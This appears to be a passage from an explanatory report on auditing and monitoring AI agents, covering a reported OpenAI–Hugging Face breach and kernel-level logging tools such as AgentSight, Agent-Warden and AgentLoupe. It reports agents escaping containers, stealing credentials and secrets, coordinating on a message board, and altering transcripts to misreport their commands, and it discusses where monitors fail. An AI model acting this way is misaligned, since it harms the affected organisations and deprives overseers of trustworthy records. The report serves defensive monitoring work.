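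On 19 July, a response within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read 956 stored secrets. The alert came at 12:03 and they read the secrets at 14:43, almost three hours before OpenAI began to stop the runs. On 11 July, a response within an hour would have been too slow to prevent the first theft. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the message board by 05:04. Responding within an hour would still have limited the damage, since the agents took much of the rest of that weekend to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but to prevent the theft, a monitor would have had to flag the preparations.

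### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The timeline makes this plausible. A day before the first theft, agents had already been posting on the rebuilt message board for about 36 hours, and some had broken out of their containers and reached the internet. They often described all of this explicitly in their reasoning, where a monitor could have found it.

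But OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for. During the investigation, it improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the present system includes those improvements, as seems likely, the test resembles ActPlane's second test, which reused the sequences that had guided its revision. The result shows that the monitor can recognise this incident, but other incidents might look quite different.

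A fairer test than the retrospective one may already exist. OpenAI had monitored many of its large training runs before the incident, and the message board first appeared in training runs in May. OpenAI doesn't say whether the older monitors covered those runs. If they did and raised no alarm, that result would be more informative, because nobody had yet adjusted the monitor to find message boards.

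OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If it ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 200, staff would get 100 false alerts. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours. Under that pressure, staff might start to dismiss alerts quickly, as Anthropic's paid testers did with approval prompts.

On 27 June staff received an alert, understood roughly what was happening and let the run continue. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff must now pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false, and this rule is probably more valuable than the improved detection. Because the activity was real, the rule should have stopped the run in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

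The method also depends on models continuing to reason openly. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data were clearly interested in altering the record of their actions, but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, but METR wasn't sure. A model that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might write less freely.

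### What independent reviewers could establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers noted the gaps, and OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board. With the larger set, the reviewers substantially expanded and revised their account. An auditor who sees only the records that a company considers relevant could easily miss how an incident began.

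The reviewers estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts have short gaps, often because a container had reset. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a command or output that differed from what really happened. The cases the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests, but the reviewers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

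This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may be referring to other records or to earlier training runs, but it doesn't explain the difference. The reviewers' finding matters more to anyone designing an audit log, because a transcript is weak evidence of what a command did if the agent can interfere with the program that runs it and reports the result.

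The reviewers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. METR's main findings rest on several kinds of evidence and are probably sound, but the details of what individual agents intended are less certain.

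METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded several subjects from the review, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. METR therefore didn't test the claim about paging staff a day early. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but doesn't say whether this claim was one of them.

### From a hacking test to ordinary work

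The evaluation differed from normal use in ways that made an attack much more likely. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and auto-review that OpenAI's customers get. Their task was to break into software. For many of them the task was impossible, and some could work for days.

OpenAI has since measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, running the model with the harness and instructions of OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100, though that figure describes the favourable results. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 agents in the attack, and one agent was enough to find the exposed credentials and share them. However, so few agents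 might never have formed a group.

The events of May are better evidence about ordinary work, because the agents weren't doing hacking tasks. One had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. The agent that left the first message four days later was also missing a file. Office agents often run into missing files and blocked links. However, these models were in training and lacked the usual safeguards, so the episodes don't show how often a released product would behave this way.

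Other developers are affected too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 cases, involving several large developers, in which agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. Nobody can calculate a rate from this list without knowing how many runs the cases came from.

The weaknesses in OpenAI's set-up are more relevant to ordinary deployments than the agents' behaviour is. Shared credentials, a service that every agent can write to, and alerts that staff may dismiss without investigating would cause trouble even with well-behaved models, for instance when one agent reads a prompt injection and saves it where others will read it. A company can check for the first two weaknesses in an afternoon by having one agent save a harmless file to every service it can reach, then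 checking whether a second agent can open any of the files and whether the logs identify the agent that wrote each one.

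## AgentSight and its successors: recording what a shell command does

In the OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation, about 7% of the transcripts showed a command or an output that differed from what had happened. But even an accurate transcript omits most of what a shell command does. It contains the command and its output, because the harness handles both. Once the shell starts a program, that program can open files and start other programs without involving the harness.

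The operating system does handle those events, and security tools can log them, but a system log doesn't show why they happened. AgentSight, a research system from August 2025, joins the two kinds of record. Two successors from autumn 2026, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe, follow an agent's effects further.

### One script in two records

In the earlier example, an agent runs `python3 totals.py` to add up travel costs. Suppose the script reads twelve invoices from the finance folder and the salary file from the HR folder, then prints one total. The transcript shows the command and the total. The system log shows a Python process, under the employee's account, opening thirteen data files and many of Python's own files.

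Only the system log records that the script opened the salary file. But if the employee had asked the agent to compare travel costs with payroll, opening that file was part of the task, and a reviewer would have to read the transcript to find her request. The reviewer therefore needs both records and a reliable way to match them.

Companies can buy parts of this. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Compliance API gives a company its Claude Code transcripts. The API doesn't cover settings on the developer's computer, scripts that Claude Code runs automatically, or other companies' models. *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams* (Veloso, 2026) reports that TrendAI's monitoring product now shows Claude Code's prompts and tool calls alongside records from computers and networks. This saves reviewers from switching between systems, but it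 doesn't establish that one event caused another.

### AgentSight

AgentSight uses eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. An administrator attaches a program to a point, such as the kernel function that opens files, and the program runs each time the computer reaches that point. The kernel checks the program before loading it and rejects it if it might crash the system or never finish.

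AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects two streams of data. One is the agent's traffic with the model, which is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it inside the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. The other is system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel to start a program, open a file or connect to an address. AgentSight keeps only the calls made by the agent and its descendant processes.

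It then uses three clues to match system calls to the model's responses:

- The process that made the call descends from the agent.
- The call came shortly after a response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, address or command in the response also appears in the call.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

The researchers ran Claude Code on an Ubuntu server and timed three jobs, three times each, with and without AgentSight. The monitoring added 3.4% to the time needed to study a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling a program.

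The AgentSight paper tests detection only in case studies. In one, a prompt injection led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the others, AgentSight found a research agent that kept repeating a failed search, and coding agents waiting for each other's files. These cases show that the method can work, but the paper doesn't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

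The timing clue is weak for slow programs. If `totals.py` runs for ten minutes, most of its system calls come long after the response that started it. The process tree still connects them to the agent, but if the agent has run several other commands in the meantime, a reviewer may not be able to tell which response caused them. The captured traffic includes the model's reasoning only if the provider sends it, so a company may see less of it than OpenAI does in its chain-of-thought monitoring.

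### Agent-Warden: files that pass between processes

Suppose the agent saves its total in a file, and the company's reporting program reads that file an hour later. The reporting program isn't a descendant of the agent's process, so AgentSight would ignore it.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this case by marking both processes and files. The agent's process starts with a mark, and its child processes inherit it. When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark, and any process that later reads the file gets it too. For an event that carries data from A to B, the rule is

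mark(B) after = mark(B) before OR mark(A)

Agent-Warden also marks a parent process when a marked child ends, even if no data passed between them. This keeps short-lived helper programs connected to whatever started them, but it creates some false links. Marks can also spread widely because the rule never removes them. If the reporting program runs continuously, everything it writes after reading one file from the agent is marked, much as confidentiality labels accumulate in an agent that reads many documents.

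The test used one scripted scenario, in which the agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same computer later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by the agent's own software, could not follow the chain that far. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two versions of the software and two types of processor. The researchers had designed the scenario and knew the right answer, so the 120 successes show that the result is repeatable, but not how accurate Agent-Warden would be on an agent's unscripted work. The later read also came within about 80 seconds of the start, so the test didn't cover delays of hours or days.

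Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a workload that repeatedly started programs and read, wrote and renamed files.

It doesn't record prompts or network connections, so it can show that `totals.py` read the salary file, but not why the script did so or whether it sent the contents anywhere. It also misses memory-mapped reads, in which a program treats a file as part of its own memory. It can therefore miss files read during ordinary searches, because ripgrep, which Li and colleagues' small agent used for most of its commands, sometimes reads files this way. The marks on files disappear when the computer restarts, and can disappear earlier if it runs short of memory.

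### AgentLoupe: actions that run later

An agent can also schedule a command to run after the agent itself has finished. If an employee asks for a nightly backup, for example, the agent writes a script and adds it to the system's schedule. The scheduler, whose process doesn't descend from the agent's, then starts the script each night. Agent-Warden could follow the script file from one process to the other, but it couldn't identify the request that led to the script.

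*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) captures the model's traffic as AgentSight does, and gives each new prompt a number. The process handling the prompt gets that number as a label and passes it to its child processes, the files it writes and the network connections it opens. When the scheduler's process opens the backup script, it picks up the script's label, so the log connects the two o'clock backup to the employee's prompt.

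AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by assigning a new number to each independent prompt and recording a link to the old number. A reviewer can then see that an earlier session influenced a later one, while the two histories stay separate.

Bao and colleagues report two case studies with Claude Code. In one, the agent prepared a harmful command that later ran, and in the other, an instruction saved in one session affected a later session. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries for the first case and 126 for the second, and traced both to the interactions that caused them. A language model that read the records rated both cases as serious threats. The paper doesn't report how the model rated harmless sessions, so the model's false-alarm rate is unknown.

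The researchers argue that AgentSight would have missed both links. That follows from AgentSight's design and is probably right, but they haven't tested it and list a direct comparison as future work. They also say they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

Averaged over five runs of each job, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time, and AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5%. With label tracking switched off, AgentLoupe added at most 3.1%, so most of its added time came from label tracking.

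| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events captured | Model traffic, programs started, files opened, connections | Programs started and ended; files read, written and renamed | Model traffic, programs started, files opened and written, connections |
| Connects an action to | A model response | The agent | A numbered prompt |
| Evidence of accuracy | Three case studies | One scripted scenario, correct in 120 of 120 runs | Two case studies |
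| Added running time, in its own paper | 0.4–4.9% | 0.2–3.5% | 4.5–8.0% |
| Main gap | Later actions by unrelated processes | Prompts and network connections | Unknown rate of wrong or missing links |

### Large searches and other kernels

None of the three papers tests a search of a large document collection, which is the main reason to give a research agent a shell. One grep over 10,000 documents opens 10,000 files, about twenty times the number of events in AgentSight's prompt-injection case. Li and colleagues' small agent ran 3,168 commands to answer 100 questions about 100,195 documents. If each command had opened every document, a complete log would contain about 317 million file openings, or about 63 gigabytes at 200 bytes an entry.

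A company can avoid most of this by saving a list of the collection's files once, then recording only that a command opened all of them. The monitor must still detect when a command skips some of those files or opens others outside the collection. The measured slowdowns may also understate the effect on such searches, since the monitoring program runs every time a command opens a file.

One monitor on the host computer can cover many containers, but it can't record which files programs open inside a microVM, because a microVM has its own kernel. A company that moves its agents into microVMs for stronger isolation therefore needs a monitor inside each one to keep recording which files are opened.

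All three research teams tested on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Many developers use Windows or a Mac, and a company would need a different monitoring tool for those computers.

### More commands than people can read

BeyondTrust, a security company, sells one for those two systems. When it launched the product in November 2026, it published figures from early customers, which Lagonsin (2026) reports in *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security with new research*. Over four weeks, coding agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt. Trent (2026) points out in *One Prompt, Ten Commands* that some of the requested commands may never have run successfully.

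BeyondTrust benefits from reporting a large number, and early customers of such a product may not be typical. But ten commands per prompt isn't surprising, since Li and colleagues' agents often made more than 30 tool calls to answer one question.

Reading every command at 30 seconds each would take

1,280,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 10,700 hours

That is full-time work for 67 people, assuming each works 160 hours in four weeks. Thirty seconds is enough to review a simple grep but not a script, and the estimate includes no time for checking which files a command opened.

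The agents also act in places that a monitor on the laptop can't record. According to Lagonsin, 85% of the coding-agent users had connected at least one MCP server, and those users had an average of 4.35. If such a server runs elsewhere, the laptop's log can show the connection but not what the server did, so each server needs its own log.

### Sampling

A random sample of 1% would contain 12,800 commands, and one person could read them in about 107 hours. If none of them was harmful, the reviewer could be 95% confident that the harmful share was below about 3 in 12,800. The full set of 1.28 million commands could still contain up to about 300 harmful ones.

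Sampling therefore suits questions about how often something happens, such as how many commands read files outside the project. It is poor at catching a rare theft, because a single harmful command has only a 1% chance of being sampled. Reviewers can improve the odds by reading every command that opened a sensitive folder or ran outside the sandbox, and sampling the rest. They should also sample whole prompts, keeping each request together with all the commands that followed from it, because a command often makes sense only in that context.

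### Automated review

Even if a model reads everything, people still have to check its alarms. Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate for Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, 1.28 million commands would produce about 5,100 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 430 hours, or just under three full-time reviewers, which a company of that size can afford. Auto mode also missed some harmful actions.

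Anthropic has reviewed records on a much larger scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed that it had missed some such transcripts, and these contained a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four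 cases and no others as serious.

The first search missed the fourth case because its transcripts were never in the set, so a better reviewing model wouldn't have helped. The wider search fixed that problem, but its first stage would miss an agent that misused local files without leaving any sign of internet access. A company that wants to find wrongful reads needs a first stage that checks for them, for instance by comparing the files each command opened with the files its task required.

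METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives another reason for caution about automated monitoring. The report argues that misalignment in Anthropic's models, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It bases this partly on monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff use the models, including automated review after the fact. In the review, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

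Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. They worked only from the internal version, didn't test the monitoring themselves, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but removed nothing. Their judgement suggests that customers should be sceptical of any developer's public account of its monitoring, and ask how often its monitors miss planted examples.

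### Protecting the record

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display an agent's actions as security-critical infrastructure. Current models still leave plenty of evidence when they misbehave, but later models may hide their actions better. Rein cites an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

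A kernel monitor's record is harder to falsify than the harness's own transcript, because the agent's programs can't open a file without going through the kernel. Zheng and colleagues call the kernel boundary tamper-proof, but that holds only while the agent doesn't control the kernel, which Cui and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption failed on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents took over a host machine.

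The monitor should therefore send each record promptly to a separate system, where the agent's machine can add entries but can't change or delete them. An agent that later took over the machine could stop new records or send false ones, but the earlier ones would survive. An alarm should go off if a busy machine suddenly stops sending records.

Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, because they can contain text written to mislead whoever reads them. The models that analyse AgentSight's and AgentLoupe's records read the same kind of material, so they could be misled too. A company can reduce the risk by giving the reviewing model no tools and by using fixed rules for the clearest violations, such as any read of the salary file.

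### What to record

What a log should contain depends on the questions a reviewer will have to answer. Most of the answers come from different parts of the system:

| Question | What the log needs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| For whom did the agent act? | Identifiers for the user, agent and session | Harness |
| Why did it run the command? | The prompt and response, linked to the command | Harness or captured model traffic |
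| What did the script do? | A copy of the script as it was when it ran | Harness or a monitor on the machine |
| Which files did it open? | Each path, and which version of the file | Kernel monitor |
| What could have left? | Destinations and amounts of data sent | Network proxy or kernel monitor |
| What did the model see? | The full text returned to the model | Harness or captured model traffic |
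| Who allowed it? | The person, rule or reviewing model that approved it | Harness |

NIST's planned project on agent logs deals with the first question. An agent often writes a short program, runs it and then changes or deletes it. Without a saved copy of the script, which is easy to forget, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the log entry `python3 totals.py`.

A log should also show where it is incomplete. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each message to or from the model and flags any message it cuts short. When Microsoft's Copilot audit log left out file names, it did not flag the omission, so customers had no reason to doubt the log.

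### Retention and privacy

Anthropic's fourth case dated from January and came to light in August. A company that deleted its agents' transcripts after 90 days would no longer have had the January ones to search. Delayed actions are another reason to keep records for a long time, since a scheduled script may run for months after the session that created it.

But a full log is a second copy of the data the agent read. In the service-account example, one grep returned 120 lines from files the user had no right to see. A log of the full output also contains those lines, so anyone who can read the log can read them, whatever the permissions on the original files. AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture the model's decrypted traffic, so their records can also contain passwords the agent came across and personal remarks in employees' prompts.

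A company can remove some of this before storing it. The developer blog Tech Adventures in Business Central, in *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026), describes sending usage data from Claude Code and GitHub Copilot through a small collector that filters it and hashes some of it before passing it on. A hash is a short code computed from data. Identical files have the same hash, so an investigator can check whether the agent opened a particular version of a contract even though the log contains none of its text. Hashing is poor protection for short, predictable values such as salaries, because someone can hash every likely value and look for a match.

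Separate storage periods can resolve much of the conflict. A company could keep paths, hashes, commands and network destinations for a year or more, and delete the text after a few weeks unless a monitor has flagged the session. It could also require a second person's approval to open the stored text, and log each access. The records kept longer need access controls too, since commands and paths can reveal sensitive information.

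Early deletion can remove evidence that an investigation needs. In Anthropic's search, the evidence was in the transcripts, and an organisation that had kept only paths and destinations might have seen unexpected connections without being able to tell what the model was trying to do. For agents with powerful permissions or unusual tasks, such as hacking tests, the full text is worth keeping for at least a year. Early deletion is much better suited to an agent that answers routine questions about employees' medical leave, because its transcripts are sensitive and its permissions can be narrow.
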